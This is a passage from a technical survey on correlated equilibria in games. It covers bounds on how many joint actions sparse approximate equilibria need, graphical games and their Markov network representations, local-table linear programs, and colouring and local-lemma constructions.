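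2. Draw k joint actions from it. The expected gain from any swap function is at most ε/2, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average gain over the list reaches ε with probability at most e^(−kε²/8).
3. By the union bound, the list fails with probability at most n·m^b·e^(−kε²/8), which is below 1 once k exceeds 8(b ln m + ln n)/ε².

With the published value of b, every game has a k-uniform ε-CE for

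k > 264 ln m (ln m + ln n + ln(1/ε) + ln 16)/ε⁴.

One logarithm comes from the size of each player's list in the Nash equilibrium, and the other comes from the m possible replacements for each action on that list.

The constants are so large that, with two players and ε = 0.1, the bound is lower than the one for sampling an arbitrary CE only when each player has more than about 240,000 actions. For two players, it is simpler and better to take the product of their two sparse strategies, which is an approximate CE. With three or more players, the product is longer because its length grows exponentially with n.

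| Approximate equilibrium, ε = 0.1, a million actions each | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|
| All joint actions | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| CE, sampling an arbitrary CE | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
| CE, sampling a sparse Nash equilibrium | 714 million | 729 million |
| CE, product of sparse strategies | 9.2 million | 30 billion |
| CCE, sampling | 2,902 | 2,983 |

The existence of an exact CE follows from linear programming, but this proof that a sparse approximate CE exists relies on the existence of a Nash equilibrium, and so on a fixed-point theorem. In *Informational Bounds on Equilibria (a Survey)*, Babichenko (2019) knew of no proof that avoids this step, even for two players.

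### Two definitions of an approximate correlated equilibrium

All these bounds for CE use the definition with swap functions. Some authors require only that no *single* replacement gain more than ε. *Bounds for the Communication Complexity of Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (Ko and Schvartzman, 2017) names this weaker condition after Hart and Mas-Colell, who used it to study learning. The two definitions agree at ε = 0, but for positive ε they can differ by a factor of m, since a swap function may combine m replacements that each gain ε.

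The weaker condition restricts very little when m is large, because a mediator can satisfy it in any game by spreading the recommendations over 1/ε actions. Babichenko points out that even uniform play over all joint actions satisfies it with ε = 1/m.

In the labelled game with 500,000 labels, the definitions diverge widely for the distribution that attaches one outcome to each label. A player can gain at most 1/500,000 by changing a single recommendation, but one of the players can gain at least 1/2 by changing every losing recommendation.

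The weaker condition is still nontrivial when ε is far below 1/m. *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games* (2017) uses it to prove that players who each know only their own payoffs must exchange on the order of m bits to find an approximate equilibrium. The result requires ε to be at most 1/(24m³), which rules out the trivial solutions.

Goldberg and Roth study a condition stricter than both. In a *well-supported* ε-CE, a player who has heard a recommendation expects to gain at most ε by disobeying it, however rare the recommendation is. They compare it with the ordinary definition in a game where the players stand in a line and each chooses 0 or 1. The first player gets a payoff of 1 for choosing 1, and every other player gets a payoff of 1 for copying the player in front. In the only exact equilibrium, everyone chooses 1.

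Suppose the mediator picks a number r from 0 to 9 uniformly at random, tells the first r players to show 1 and tells the rest to show 0. Only player r + 1 would gain by disobeying, and any given player is in this position with probability at most 1/10. The ten joint actions therefore form a 0.1-CE, even though everybody from the tenth player on always shows 0. In a well-supported ε-CE with ε < 1, no player is ever told to show 0. The first player would disobey, so the second player, knowing this, would disobey too, and so on for every later player.

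For two players, a product of two sparse strategies can satisfy even this strict condition, because the lists in the two-player sampling proof contain only near-best replies, and under independent play a player learns nothing about the opponent's action from a recommendation.

### Two players save nothing by correlating

The product of two lists of s actions has s² joint actions, so with s of order log(m)/ε² the joint support is of order log²(m)/ε⁴. The lower bounds for zero-sum games don't rule out a correlated equilibrium with fewer joint actions. They show only that each player needs about s actions, and a list of s joint actions can contain s different actions for each player. Ko and Schvartzman pointed out this gap between log m and log² m in 2017. Soleymani and colleagues have since proved that log² m is necessary, even in zero-sum games.

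The reason is that each recommendation gives away information about the opponent. Suppose the payoffs always add up to 1, and let both players make the best possible use of their recommendations. If everybody obeys, the two payoffs add up to 1, so the players' gains add up to

(player 1's expected payoff from best replies) + (player 2's expected payoff from best replies) − 1.

After any recommendation, a best reply earns at least the player's value of the game, and the two values also add up to 1. In an ε-CE, the two players' expected gains from switching to best replies add up to at most 2ε, so after most recommendations the opponent's actions must follow a nearly optimal strategy. For exact equilibria this is a theorem of Forges, which Babichenko and colleagues use in a proof about computing sparse equilibria. In a CCE, only the opponent's overall distribution must be nearly optimal, which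 is a much weaker condition.

The mediator's distribution can be written as a table with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2. If a nearly optimal strategy needs at least s actions for either player, then, exceptions aside, each column in use must have at least s nonzero entries. These lie in different rows, and each of those rows must also have at least s nonzero entries, so the distribution uses at least s² joint actions.

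Althöfer's hide-and-seek game does not quite fit this argument, because the seeker needs only two actions. Soleymani and colleagues credit an anonymous reviewer with the remark that a symmetric version gives a lower bound of order log² m for small constant ε. In one such version, each player hides in one of ℓ locations and searches half of the other player's locations, and the two results are averaged.

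A recommendation to player 2 is revealing if it narrows player 1's hiding place down to at most ℓ/2 locations. Player 2 can then search all of them and expect at least 1/4 more than the value of the game. Because the average excess is at most 2ε, revealing recommendations have a total probability of at most 8ε. Together, the other recommendations must have player 2 hide in more than ℓ/2 different locations. Otherwise player 1 could search those locations and expect at least 1/4 − 4ε more than the value, which exceeds the 2ε limit when ε < 1/24. So there are more than ℓ/2 unrevealing recommendations, and each occurs with more than ℓ/2 actions of player 1. Every ε-CE with ε < 1/24 therefore has more than ℓ²/4 joint actions, which is of order log² m because log₂ m is only slightly larger than ℓ.

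To get the factor 1/ε⁴ as well, Soleymani and colleagues fill an m × m table with random signs. Player 1 gets 1 where the sign is plus and 0 where it is minus, and player 2 gets the reverse. After the obedient payoffs cancel, their proof has three main steps.

1. **One recommendation.** Fix a recommendation to player 1 and the probabilities of player 2's actions that go with it. Let p be a small multiple of log m. Among player 1's m actions, there is very probably one that wins against all the p likeliest of these actions and is also about √p standard deviations luckier than average against the rest. Measured in signs, a best reply earns at least a constant times

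   (sum of the p largest probabilities) + √p · √(sum of the squares of the others).

2. **All recommendations at once.** The mediator may choose the probabilities after seeing the game, so the same table of signs must work for every choice. For any one choice, the chance of failure is at most e^(−m^(3/4)). A fine grid of choices that use at most √m actions has about e^(C√m·log m) points for some constant C, few enough for the union bound.

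3. **All rows and columns.** Let S be the total of the expression in step 1 over every row and column of the mediator's table. If S is below 1/2, removing the p largest entries of each row and column leaves more than half of the probability. An inequality of Blei then limits how concentrated the remaining entries can be. For entries b, it states that (Σ b^(4/3))^(3/4) is at most the geometric mean of two sums, the Euclidean lengths of all the rows and those of all the columns. A table with k entries has a total of at most k^(1/4) times the left-hand side. Together, these facts give S > √p/k^(1/4).

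In a square block of s × s equal entries, Blei's inequality and the bound on the total both hold with equality. The product of two uniform lists is therefore the extreme case. The result is that in such a game, any distribution with at most k joint actions lets some player gain at least

c · min(1, √(ln m)/k^(1/4))

for a constant c > 0. Setting this equal to ε and solving for k gives the order log²(m)/ε⁴. For large m, almost all tables of random signs have this property.

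The theorem covers lists of up to √m joint actions, so ε must be at least of order √(log m)/m^(1/8) and below some constant. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, log²(m)/ε⁴ is less than √m only when each player has more than about 10^14 actions. With a million actions per player, the theorem applies to lists of at most 1,000 joint actions, far fewer than the 9.2 million that the product construction uses.

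In the worst case, CE of two-player games need about the square of the number of joint actions that CCE need, whether the equilibria are exact or approximate. Exact CCE need on the order of m joint actions and exact CE need m², while ε-CCE need about log(m)/ε² and ε-CE need about log²(m)/ε⁴. The lower bound for ε-CE also applies to learning from repeated play, because a record of T rounds contains at most T joint actions. In these worst-case games, the record can't be an ε-CE until T is of order log²(m)/ε⁴.

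### More players

The two-player bound extends to any number of players, because one can add players whose payoffs are constant and whose actions don't affect the others' payoffs. If n is at most a fixed power of m, the upper bound of Babichenko and colleagues also has order log²(m)/ε⁴ in the range the theorem covers. The same reasoning shows that the order for CCE is log(m)/ε². The uncertain cases are therefore games with far more players than any fixed power of the number of actions.

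With only two actions per player, CE and CCE nearly coincide, and sampling gives a list of order log(n)/ε² joint actions. Hart and Nisan call lists of this order essentially minimal, but Babichenko and colleagues knew of no lower bound that grows with n. They ask whether some family of two-action games requires c log n joint actions for a constant c, or whether a number that depends only on ε is always enough. A well-chosen list of four joint actions works for any number of matching-pennies pairs, so those games do not settle the question.

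As with Nash equilibria, a list of constant length is enough if the mediator may leave a fraction δ of the players dissatisfied. The condition is

k ≥ 2 ln(m/δ)/ε²,

which does not depend on n. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1%, it gives 1,060 joint actions, the same number that satisfies all of a hundred players. In a game with a billion players, a list of that length can satisfy at least 99% of them. Whether one of constant length can satisfy them all is the open question.

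## Graphical games and compact descriptions of their equilibria

A correlated equilibrium (CE) that uses few joint actions can be written as a short list. A distribution over very many joint actions can also have a short description if it follows a pattern, as the distribution of a hundred independent coin tosses does. When each player interacts with only a few others, one small local table per player can describe the equilibria of the whole game.

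### Payoffs that depend on neighbours

Kearns, Littman and Singh introduced graphical games in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2001). Each player is a vertex of an undirected graph, and player i's payoff depends only on the actions of i and i's neighbours, the players linked to i. The neighbourhood N(i) consists of i and these neighbours, and a_N(i) denotes their actions in the joint action a. A game has degree d if no player has more than d neighbours.

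With two actions per player, each payoff table then has at most 2^(d+1) entries, so describing the game takes at most n·2^(d+1) numbers instead of n·2^n. For 100 players, that is 800 numbers at d = 2 and 204,800 at d = 10, against about 1.27 × 10^32 for the full tables. Any game is a graphical game on the graph that links every pair of players, but then d = n − 1 and the tables are full size.

Players can still affect others far away. In Goldberg and Roth's line of players, each player copies the one in front, and each payoff depends on only two actions. Yet the first player's preference for 1 determines what all the others do in the exact equilibrium.

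### Simple games with complicated equilibria

Suppose 100 players form 50 pairs, and both members of a pair get 1 if they choose the same action, 0 or 1, and nothing if they differ. The game takes 400 numbers to describe. The 2^50 joint actions in which every pair agrees are all Nash equilibria. Any mixture of Nash equilibria is a CE, because the gain from a swap function is the average of its gains in the separate equilibria, none of which is positive. So every distribution over these 2^50 joint actions is a CE, and an arbitrary one takes about 10^15 numbers to write down. Kakade, Kearns and colleagues (2003) start from this problem in *Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games*.

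Such an equilibrium can contain correlations that don't affect any player's payoff. For example, a mediator could choose uniformly among the Nash equilibria in which an even number of pairs play 1. The actions of any 49 pairs are then independent, but together they determine what the 50th pair does. This doesn't matter to the players because each one's payoff depends only on their own action and their partner's.

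### Equilibria with the same neighbourhood marginals

To remove these correlations, Kakade and colleagues look only at neighbourhood marginals. The neighbourhood marginal P(a_N(i)) is the probability that player i and the neighbours choose the actions a_N(i). It determines player i's expected payoff. It also determines what i can gain by playing j′ whenever the mediator recommends j, which is

Σ P(a_N(i)) · [uᵢ(j′, the neighbours' actions) − uᵢ(a_N(i))],

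summed over all a_N(i) in which i plays j. If two distributions have the same neighbourhood marginals, all players therefore have the same payoffs and the same gains from every swap function in both. Either both are ε-CEs or neither is.

A distribution over joint actions can give every player the same expected payoff as an equilibrium without being an equilibrium. In matching pennies, each player gets 1/2 on average when both toss fair coins. They get the same if a mediator always recommends heads to the matcher and tosses a fair coin to choose the mismatcher's recommendation, but the mismatcher would then gain by always playing tails.

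Even less information is needed when a player's payoff is a sum of separate payoffs from each link, as in *Approximating Correlated Equilibria using Relaxations on the Marginal Polytope* (Kamisetty, Xing and Langmead, 2011). Only the marginals of linked pairs then matter. If a player has 20 neighbours and everyone has two actions, 20 tables of four entries replace one table of 2,097,152. *Correlated Equilibria for Approximate Variational Inference in MRFs* (Ortiz, Wang and Gong, 2017) uses the same reduction for payoffs that are sums over small groups of players.

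### Markov networks

A Markov network describes a joint distribution as a product of local factors. In the version that Kakade and colleagues use, each player i has a table ψᵢ that assigns a nonnegative number, called a potential, to every a_N(i), and

Q(a) = (1/Z) · ψ₁(a_N(1)) · ψ₂(a_N(2)) · … · ψₙ(a_N(n)),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tables have exactly as many entries as the game's payoff tables.

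By their representation theorem, for every CE P of a graphical game, some Markov network on the game's graph is also a CE and gives every player the same payoff as P. To prove this, they choose the distribution Q with the highest entropy among all those with the same neighbourhood marginals as P. Entropy, Σ Q(a) ln(1/Q(a)), measures how spread out a distribution is. Each required marginal probability is a linear constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ(a_N(i)). Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero makes ln Q(a) a constant plus the sum of these multipliers, one for each neighbourhood. Taking exponentials then gives Q(a) as a product of local factors.

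#### Four players in a line

Number the players 1 to 4 along the line. Their neighbourhoods are {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4}, and the network is

Q(a) = P(a₁, a₂, a₃) · P(a₂, a₃, a₄) / P(a₂, a₃).

A mediator can draw the first three actions from P and then draw a₄ knowing only a₂ and a₃. With four players, the four potential tables save no space, because they have 24 entries in total and there are only 16 joint actions. With 100 players in a line, the tables have 792 entries, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions.

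Suppose that every link is a game of matching pennies in which the lower-numbered player wants to match, and that players average their payoffs over their links. One CE chooses uniformly among the eight joint actions with an even number of heads. The actions of any three players are then distributed like three independent fair coin tosses, so the formula gives every joint action the probability (1/8)(1/8)/(1/4) = 1/16. In the network's distribution, all four players therefore toss independent fair coins, and the number of heads can be odd.

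In another CE, the mediator tosses two coins, x and y, and recommends x, y, x, y to players 1 to 4 in order. This time the formula reproduces the distribution, because players 1 and 3, who always agree, are both in the neighbourhood of player 2. The network removes only correlations that no neighbourhood contains.

#### Which players can be independent

In a Markov network, two players are independent given the actions of any group that separates them in the network's graph. Kakade and colleagues use the graph G′, which links any two players who share a neighbourhood. In the line of four players, G′ also links 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, so players 1 and 4 are independent only given the actions of both 2 and 3. Kearns instead uses the game's own graph, in which player 2 alone separates 1 from 3. This is correct if payoffs are sums over links, but not in general.

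For a counterexample, put three players in a line and let each choose heads or tails. Each outer player gets 1 for matching the middle player. The middle player gets 1/4 for each outer player who chooses differently from the middle player, plus 1/2 if the outer two agree. If the outer two share one fair coin and the middle player tosses another, the result is a CE that gives the middle player 3/4. In any CE of this game, the middle player is equally likely to play heads or tails given either outer player's action, and the outer players' chances of heads, given the middle player's action, add up to 1. If the outer players' actions were also independent given the middle player's action, they would agree at most half the time, and the middle player would get at most 1/2.

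Kearns also concludes from the theorem that only local sources of shared randomness are needed, but this is true only if players can pass the randomness on. Suppose 100 players in a line each want to match their neighbours, and the mediator tosses one coin and has everyone play the result. The neighbourhood marginals force the first and last players to agree, so the players have to pass the outcome of the toss along the whole line.

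#### An exception on graphs with cycles

The proof assumes that the maximum-entropy distribution has finite multipliers, which can fail when some joint actions have probability zero. For example, suppose four players are arranged in a square, so that the neighbourhoods are the four groups of three, and P is uniform over all joint actions except 0000 and 1110. These two differ in three places, so every pattern of actions within a group of three still has positive probability. If P were a product of potentials on these groups, every potential would have to be positive, and so would their product at 0000, where P is zero. P is still the maximum-entropy distribution, because no other distribution has the same marginals on all groups of three. Any change that preserves these marginals must add the same amount to each joint action with an even number of ones and subtract it from each of the others,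 and any nonzero amount would make the probability of either 0000 or 1110 negative.

This is a counterexample to the lemma that a network can always match the marginals exactly, but a network can come arbitrarily close. Sudderth (2013), in *Reweighted Sum-Product Belief Propagation, Convex Surrogates for Variational Learning*, shows in general that the marginals finite potentials can produce are exactly those in the interior of the set of possible marginals. If the mediator uses P with probability 1 − δ and otherwise picks a joint action uniformly at random, every joint action has positive probability, so some network matches the marginals of this mixture exactly. That network gives a δ-CE whose payoffs differ from those of P by at most δ. The exception does not arise on trees, because the network has an explicit formula there.

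### A linear program over local tables

The conditions for a CE are linear, so a linear program can find one, but the usual program has a variable for each of the m^n joint actions. Kakade and colleagues use only the local tables. Their program has a variable Pᵢ(a_N(i)) for each player i and each combination of actions in the neighbourhood, with three kinds of constraints:

- no player gains by replacing any recommended action j with any j′, by the formula above;
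- each table Pᵢ is nonnegative and adds up to 1;
- wherever two neighbourhoods overlap, their tables give the shared players the same marginal.

For a fixed number of actions, the size of the program is proportional to that of the game's description if the graph is a tree. Every CE satisfies the constraints, since its own marginals do. On a tree, the converse holds too, and every solution belongs to the CE

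Q(a) = (product of all Pᵢ(a_N(i))) / (product of P(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all links).

For four players in a line, most of the terms cancel, leaving the formula above. The program can also maximize any linear function of the tables, such as the players' total payoff, so it finds the best CE of a game on a tree in polynomial time. The general algorithms for graphical games find a CE, but not necessarily the best one.

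The tables fit together on a tree because they can be joined one at a time. If P(a, b) and P(b, c) have the same marginal on b, then P(a, b)P(b, c)/P(b) (taken as 0 when P(b) = 0) is a joint distribution with both as marginals. *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021) calls this gluing. It can continue as long as all the variables that a new table shares with the earlier ones lie in a single earlier table, and *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (2016) gives the induction. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that gluing has the highest entropy of all the ways to combine two consistent tables. Gluing therefore yields the same distribution as the proof of the representation theorem.

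This also works for any graph where G′ meets two conditions. The first is that G′ is chordal, meaning that every cycle of more than three players has a link between two players who are not next to each other on the cycle. The second is that every group of mutually linked players in G′ lies inside one neighbourhood. A long chain of triangles, each sharing one player with the next, meets both conditions. The players of a chordal graph can be added in an order where the earlier players linked to each new player are all linked to each other. One table then covers the new player and those earlier players, and *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility* (2018) uses such an order to build the joint distribution player by player.

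### Tables that do not fit together

On a graph with cycles, the local tables may agree on every overlap even when no joint distribution has them as its marginals. The smallest example uses tables for pairs of players. Three players are all linked to each other, and each player's payoff is the fraction of the other two who choose a different action. Pair tables are enough to compute these payoffs, because the payoffs add up over links. A table for a whole neighbourhood would include all three players, and the program would be exact.

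Let each of the three tables give probability 1/2 to (0, 1) and 1/2 to (1, 0). Every player plays 0 with probability 1/2 in both of their tables, so the tables are consistent. Every player gets 1, the highest possible payoff, so nobody gains by deviating, and the program's total payoff is 3. But three players with two actions cannot all differ, so the true maximum is 2. Any joint action in which two players agree and the third differs achieves this maximum and is a Nash equilibrium. A mediator cannot use the program's solution because no joint distribution matches all three tables.

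Tables for whole neighbourhoods fail in the same way on a ring of five players who want to differ from their neighbours. Each table covers three players and mixes the patterns 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. The program gives a total payoff of 5, but the true maximum is 4 because an odd ring can't alternate all the way round.

In 1962, Nikolai Vorob'ev proved that all consistent tables fit together exactly when the groups they cover are acyclic, the same condition that allows gluing. According to *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014), a problem in game theory led him to ask when consistency is enough. Atserias and Kolaitis prove the same result for a much wider class of tables, including those in databases. For any groups that are not acyclic, they construct consistent tables that do not fit together. Their construction generalizes the counting rule behind the triangle, which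 is that the action must change an even number of times on the way round a cycle and back to the start.

This counting rule can also correct the program's answer. In the triangle, the probabilities that the three pairs differ add up to at most 2, and adding this inequality lowers the answer from 3 to 2. Kamisetty and colleagues tested such cycle inequalities on random games with 16 players, two actions each and graphs of varying density. Pair tables alone gave an upper bound within 10% of the true maximum in every game, and the error stayed below 1% when the inequalities were added. The error is evidently much smaller with random payoffs than in the triangle, where it is 50% without the inequality.

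An exact method merges overlapping neighbourhoods into larger groups until the groups are acyclic. The computation it needs depends on the graph's treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest group needed when the groups only have to cover each pair of linked players. On a 30 × 30 grid, no player has more than four neighbours, but the treewidth is 30, so some table must cover at least 31 players and have over two billion entries.

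Treewidth also affects how quickly pure Nash equilibria can be found. In *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields*, Daskalakis turns a graphical game into a Markov network and uses statistical methods for such networks to find the game's pure equilibria. This is efficient when both degree and treewidth are small. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) shows that, even with two actions per player, the exponent of the running time must grow with the treewidth unless a widely believed conjecture is false.

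### Three ways to keep an equilibrium short

A joint distribution can be described compactly as a list of a few joint actions, a product of local factors, or a mixture of a few product distributions. In a mixture, the mediator picks one of the product distributions at random, and the players randomize independently according to it. Ortiz and colleagues note that a list is a special case of a mixture, because a single joint action is a product distribution in which nobody randomizes.

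In the game with 50 pairs of players who want to agree, some equilibria can be described compactly in some of these forms but not in others. The local factors in the table must follow the game's own graph, so they can link the two players in a pair but not players in different pairs.

| Equilibrium of the 50 pairs | Joint actions | Product distributions | Local factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 players show 0 or all show 1, by one coin toss | 2 | 2 | impossible |
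| Each pair tosses its own coin, and both members show the result | 2^50 | 2^50 | 50 small tables |
| Half the time all show 0, otherwise each player tosses a coin | 2^100 | 2 | impossible |
| Each player tosses a coin | 2^100 | 1 | 50 small tables |

When a single coin flip determines what every pair plays, the list has only two joint actions. Local factors on the game's graph can't describe this distribution, because they make the pairs independent and here all pairs do the same thing.

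When each of 50 pairs of players flips its own coin to choose which of two actions both will play, fifty tables of four numbers describe the equilibrium. Writing it as a mixture of product distributions takes 2^50 of them. If either member of a pair randomized independently, the pair would sometimes disagree, so each product distribution must be a single joint action.

In this example, either all hundred players play 0 or each of them tosses a coin. This distribution is a mixture of two Nash equilibria, so two product distributions describe it. Every joint action has positive probability, so a list of those joint actions is as long as possible. Local factors cannot describe the distribution because the pairs are not independent. If the two players in one pair choose different actions, all the other players must be tossing coins.

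The product distributions in a mixture need not be equilibria themselves. In the game by Moulin and Vial, the CE with payoffs of 3/4 mixes six joint actions, none of which is a Nash equilibrium. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) uses an algorithm by Christos Papadimitriou that outputs a CE as a mixture of polynomially many product distributions. The algorithm does not guarantee that these distributions are Nash equilibria, although Kearns describes them that way.

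The forms also differ in how easy they are to use. A mediator can draw a joint action directly from a list or a mixture, and can easily compute the neighbourhood marginals from either if the game has small degree. A Markov network on a tree is also easy to use, but on a general graph, even computing one player's probability of showing 0 from the potentials is NP-hard.

The table describes exact distributions, but the players' incentives depend only on neighbourhood marginals, which are the same whether everybody shares one coin or each pair has its own. A list of two joint actions can therefore replace one of 2^50. The mixture of all zeros and a hundred coins also has a short substitute. In that equilibrium each pair plays (0, 0) with probability 5/8 and each of the other three outcomes with probability 1/8. The mediator can draw one outcome with these probabilities and have all 50 pairs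 play it, which takes a uniform list of eight joint actions, five of them identical. The representation theorem instead picks the most spread-out of all equilibria with the same neighbourhood marginals. The network leaves out correlations that these marginals do not require, because they have no effect on anyone's incentives, but a short list depends on them.

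## How the number of joint actions depends on the graph

With his population argument, Babichenko showed that every graphical game of degree d has a k-uniform ε-Nash equilibrium with

k = 8d(ln n + ln m)/ε².

*Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling* later removed the factor d by using cyclic shifts. For 300 players with two actions and two neighbours each, at ε = 0.1, Babichenko's formula gives 10,236 joint actions. The later theorem gives 8,624, and its sharper version gives 1,419, whatever the graph.

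In a sparse graph, players who are far apart have no neighbours in common, so an error in one part of the graph does not affect another. This makes it possible to remove n from the bounds on both the precision of the players' probabilities and the number of joint actions.

### Probabilities on a grid

Kearns and colleagues restricted players with two actions to probabilities that are multiples of a small step. They bounded the rounding error separately for each of the 2^q joint actions of the q = d + 1 players in a neighbourhood, then added up the bounds. Their grid needs about 2^(q+2)·q·log₂(q)/ε steps between 0 and 1, which grows exponentially with the degree d but doesn't depend on n.

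Ortiz (2014), in *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games*, proved that 2md/ε steps are enough for m actions, a result that goes back to an unpublished note of 2002. A rounding argument gives a slightly better constant. It starts from an exact Nash equilibrium and rounds each player's m probabilities to multiples of 1/k. The remainders, measured in steps of 1/k, add up to a whole number r, so rounding the r largest up and the others down keeps the total at 1. The r largest remainders average at least r/m, so the rounding moves at most r(1 − r/m) steps of probability, which is at most m/4.

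Moving m/(4k) of one neighbour's probability changes a player's payoff by at most m/(4k), so all d neighbours together change it by at most dm/(4k). Unused actions stay unused, and every action in use was a best reply before the rounding. No player can then gain more than dm/(2k), and

k ≥ md/(2ε)

is enough. With two actions this is d/ε, in agreement with a bound that Kearns states without proof. At d = 2 and ε = 0.1, multiples of 1/20 suffice for 300 players or for 300 billion. For two-action games of bounded degree, this settles whether some k that doesn't depend on n is always enough, a question that remains open for two-action games in general.

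### Sampling without a union bound over players

The grid must become finer in proportion to m, whereas the number of samples depends on m only through ln m. The sampling bound contains ln n because the union bound adds the failure probabilities of all n players, as if no two failures could occur together. In a sparse graph, most of these failures are independent of one another.

The Lovász local lemma takes advantage of this. Suppose each of several bad events has probability at most p and is independent of all the others taken together, except for at most D of them. If

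e·p·(D + 1) ≤ 1,

where e is about 2.718, then there is a positive probability that none of the events happens. The number of events does not matter.

Combined with the estimate from *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling*, the lemma gives a bound without n:

1. Draw k actions for each player from an exact Nash equilibrium. Player i's bad event is that at least one of i's actions has a payoff against the neighbours' lists that is off by ε/2 or more. Its probability is at most (8m/ε)·e^(−kε²/8).
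2. This event depends only on the lists of i's neighbours. Two players' events can therefore share draws only if the players have a neighbour in common. Each of i's d neighbours has at most d − 1 other neighbours, so D is at most d(d − 1), and D + 1 is at most d².
3. The lemma applies if e·d²·(8m/ε)·e^(−kε²/8) ≤ 1. Taking logarithms gives

k ≥ (8/ε²)(ln m + 2 ln d + ln(8/ε) + 1).

With the sharper estimate for a single payoff, this becomes k ≥ (2/ε²)(ln(2m) + 2 ln d + 1). In both versions, 2 ln d + 1 replaces ln n, so the local lemma gives shorter lists than the union bound when n exceeds e·d², which for d = 2 means at least 11 players.

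The table shows the values of k for two actions and ε = 0.1, for any number of players.

| Neighbours | Original grid | Ortiz's grid | Direct rounding | Sampling | Sampling, sharper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,522 | 80 | 20 | 5,970 | 755 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 400 | 100 | 8,545 | 1,399 |
| 100 | 6.8 × 10^34 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 12,229 | 2,320 |

With two actions, sampling gives a smaller k than rounding only when there are about 270 or more neighbours. With a million actions and two neighbours, rounding needs k = 10 million, while sampling needs k = 3,379.

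The local lemma guarantees only that good lists exist. The probability of drawing them at random is positive but may be tiny, and in a very large game a random set of lists will almost certainly fail somewhere, as in the example of a million players in matching-pennies pairs.

The local lemma also needs a limit on how many players each player affects. Babichenko's definition of degree limits only how many others affect a player, so one player may affect everyone else. Every bad event then depends on that player's list, and the local lemma gives no better bound than the union bound. Rounding still works, because each payoff depends on at most d strategies.

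### Letting distant players share random numbers

If n players randomize independently, each over a list of k strategies, they can produce k^n different joint actions, which is a large number even when the lists are short. In the game with 50 matching-pennies pairs, a mediator keeps the number small by using the same two coins for every pair. A mediator can do something similar on any graph of bounded degree, because a player's incentives depend only on the marginal distribution of actions in that player's neighbourhood.

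Start from an ε-Nash equilibrium in which each player has a list of k actions.

1. Colour the players so that no two members of the same neighbourhood have the same colour. A player shares a neighbourhood with at most d neighbours and d(d − 1) neighbours of neighbours, which makes d² players. If we colour the players one at a time, at most d² colours are unavailable at each step, so d² + 1 colours are enough.
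2. For each colour, the mediator independently draws a number from 1 to k.
3. The mediator tells each player to use the action at that position on the player's own list.

Within a neighbourhood all the colours differ, so the players' actions are independent, and each follows its own list. Every neighbourhood marginal is the same as under independent play, so the mediator's distribution is an ε-CE. It uses at most

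k^(d² + 1)

joint actions, however many players there are. If the original Nash equilibrium is exact, so is the resulting CE.

When d = 1, two colours suffice and the bound is k². Here k is of order log(m)/ε², so the bound matches the lower bound of order log²(m)/ε⁴ that Soleymani and colleagues proved for two players. The exponent grows quickly with d.

### A ring of 300 players

Suppose 300 players sit in a ring and each chooses heads or tails. Players 1 to 299 each get 1 for matching the next player, and player 300 gets 1 for differing from player 1. A player who fails to do this gets 0. No joint action is a Nash equilibrium, because if players 1 to 299 all match the next player, then players 1 and 300 have made the same choice, and player 300 would gain by switching.

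In the only Nash equilibrium, every player tosses a fair coin. If some player leaned towards heads, all the players before them, back to player 1, would always show heads. Player 300 would then always show tails, and so would the players before, back to the one who leaned towards heads, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that no player can play a fixed action even in a 0.1-Nash equilibrium, because each player in the chain would show the wrong side with probability at most 0.14. Every 0.1-Nash equilibrium therefore uses all 2^300 joint actions, about 2 × 10^90.

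With a mediator, eight joint actions are enough. Each neighbourhood consists of three consecutive players, and 300 is divisible by 3, so three colours can repeat in order all the way round. The mediator tosses three coins and recommends the first result to players 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second to players 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third to the rest. Each player still considers the next player equally likely to show heads or tails, so this is an exact correlated equilibrium. The general count of d² + 1 = 5 colours would have given 32 joint actions.

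The colouring uses nothing but the graph, and one can do better by looking at the payoffs. Because players care only about the next player, two alternating coins suffice, which gives four joint actions. There is even an exact CE with three, each with probability 1/3:

| Players 1–100 | Players 101–200 | Players 201–300 | Who gets 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | tails | tails | player 100 |
| heads | heads | heads | player 300 |
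| tails | tails | heads | player 200 |

When player 100 is told "heads", the row may be the first or the second. Heads wins in the second row and tails would win in the first, so the player gains nothing by disobeying. Players 200 and 300 face the same choice in their own rows, and everybody else always gets 1. The players' total payoff in this CE is 299, compared with 150 with the coins, and no joint action can give more.

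Two joint actions are not enough for an exact CE. In each one, some player would get 0, and that player would have to receive the same recommendation in the other joint action and get 1 there. A player's payoff differs between the two joint actions only if exactly one of that player and the next receives the same recommendation in both. That one must be the player whose payoff differs, so the next player's recommendation must change. Going around the ring, recommendations could therefore switch from staying the same to changing but never switch back, which is impossible because the ring returns to its starting point.

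### Lists that grow only with the logarithm of the degree

For most graphs, colouring gives a very large number of joint actions. At ε = 0.1 with two actions, the rounded strategies give 20^5 = 3.2 million joint actions for d = 2 and 100^101 = 10^202 for d = 10. Using the first sampling bound instead of rounding raises the number for d = 2 to 7.6 × 10^18.

Applying the local lemma directly to a list of joint actions gives far smaller numbers. Draw K joint actions from an exact Nash equilibrium and let the mediator choose among them uniformly at random. Whether player i can gain depends only on what i's neighbourhood does in the K draws. Players randomize independently in a Nash equilibrium, so the tests for two players are independent unless their neighbourhoods overlap, and each player's neighbourhood overlaps with those of at most d² others. With two actions there are three swap functions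 besides obeying, and each gains ε or more with probability at most e^(−Kε²/2). The local lemma then requires

K ≥ 2(ln 3 + ln(d² + 1) + 1)/ε².

| Neighbours | Joint actions by colouring | Joint actions by sampling |
|---|---|---|
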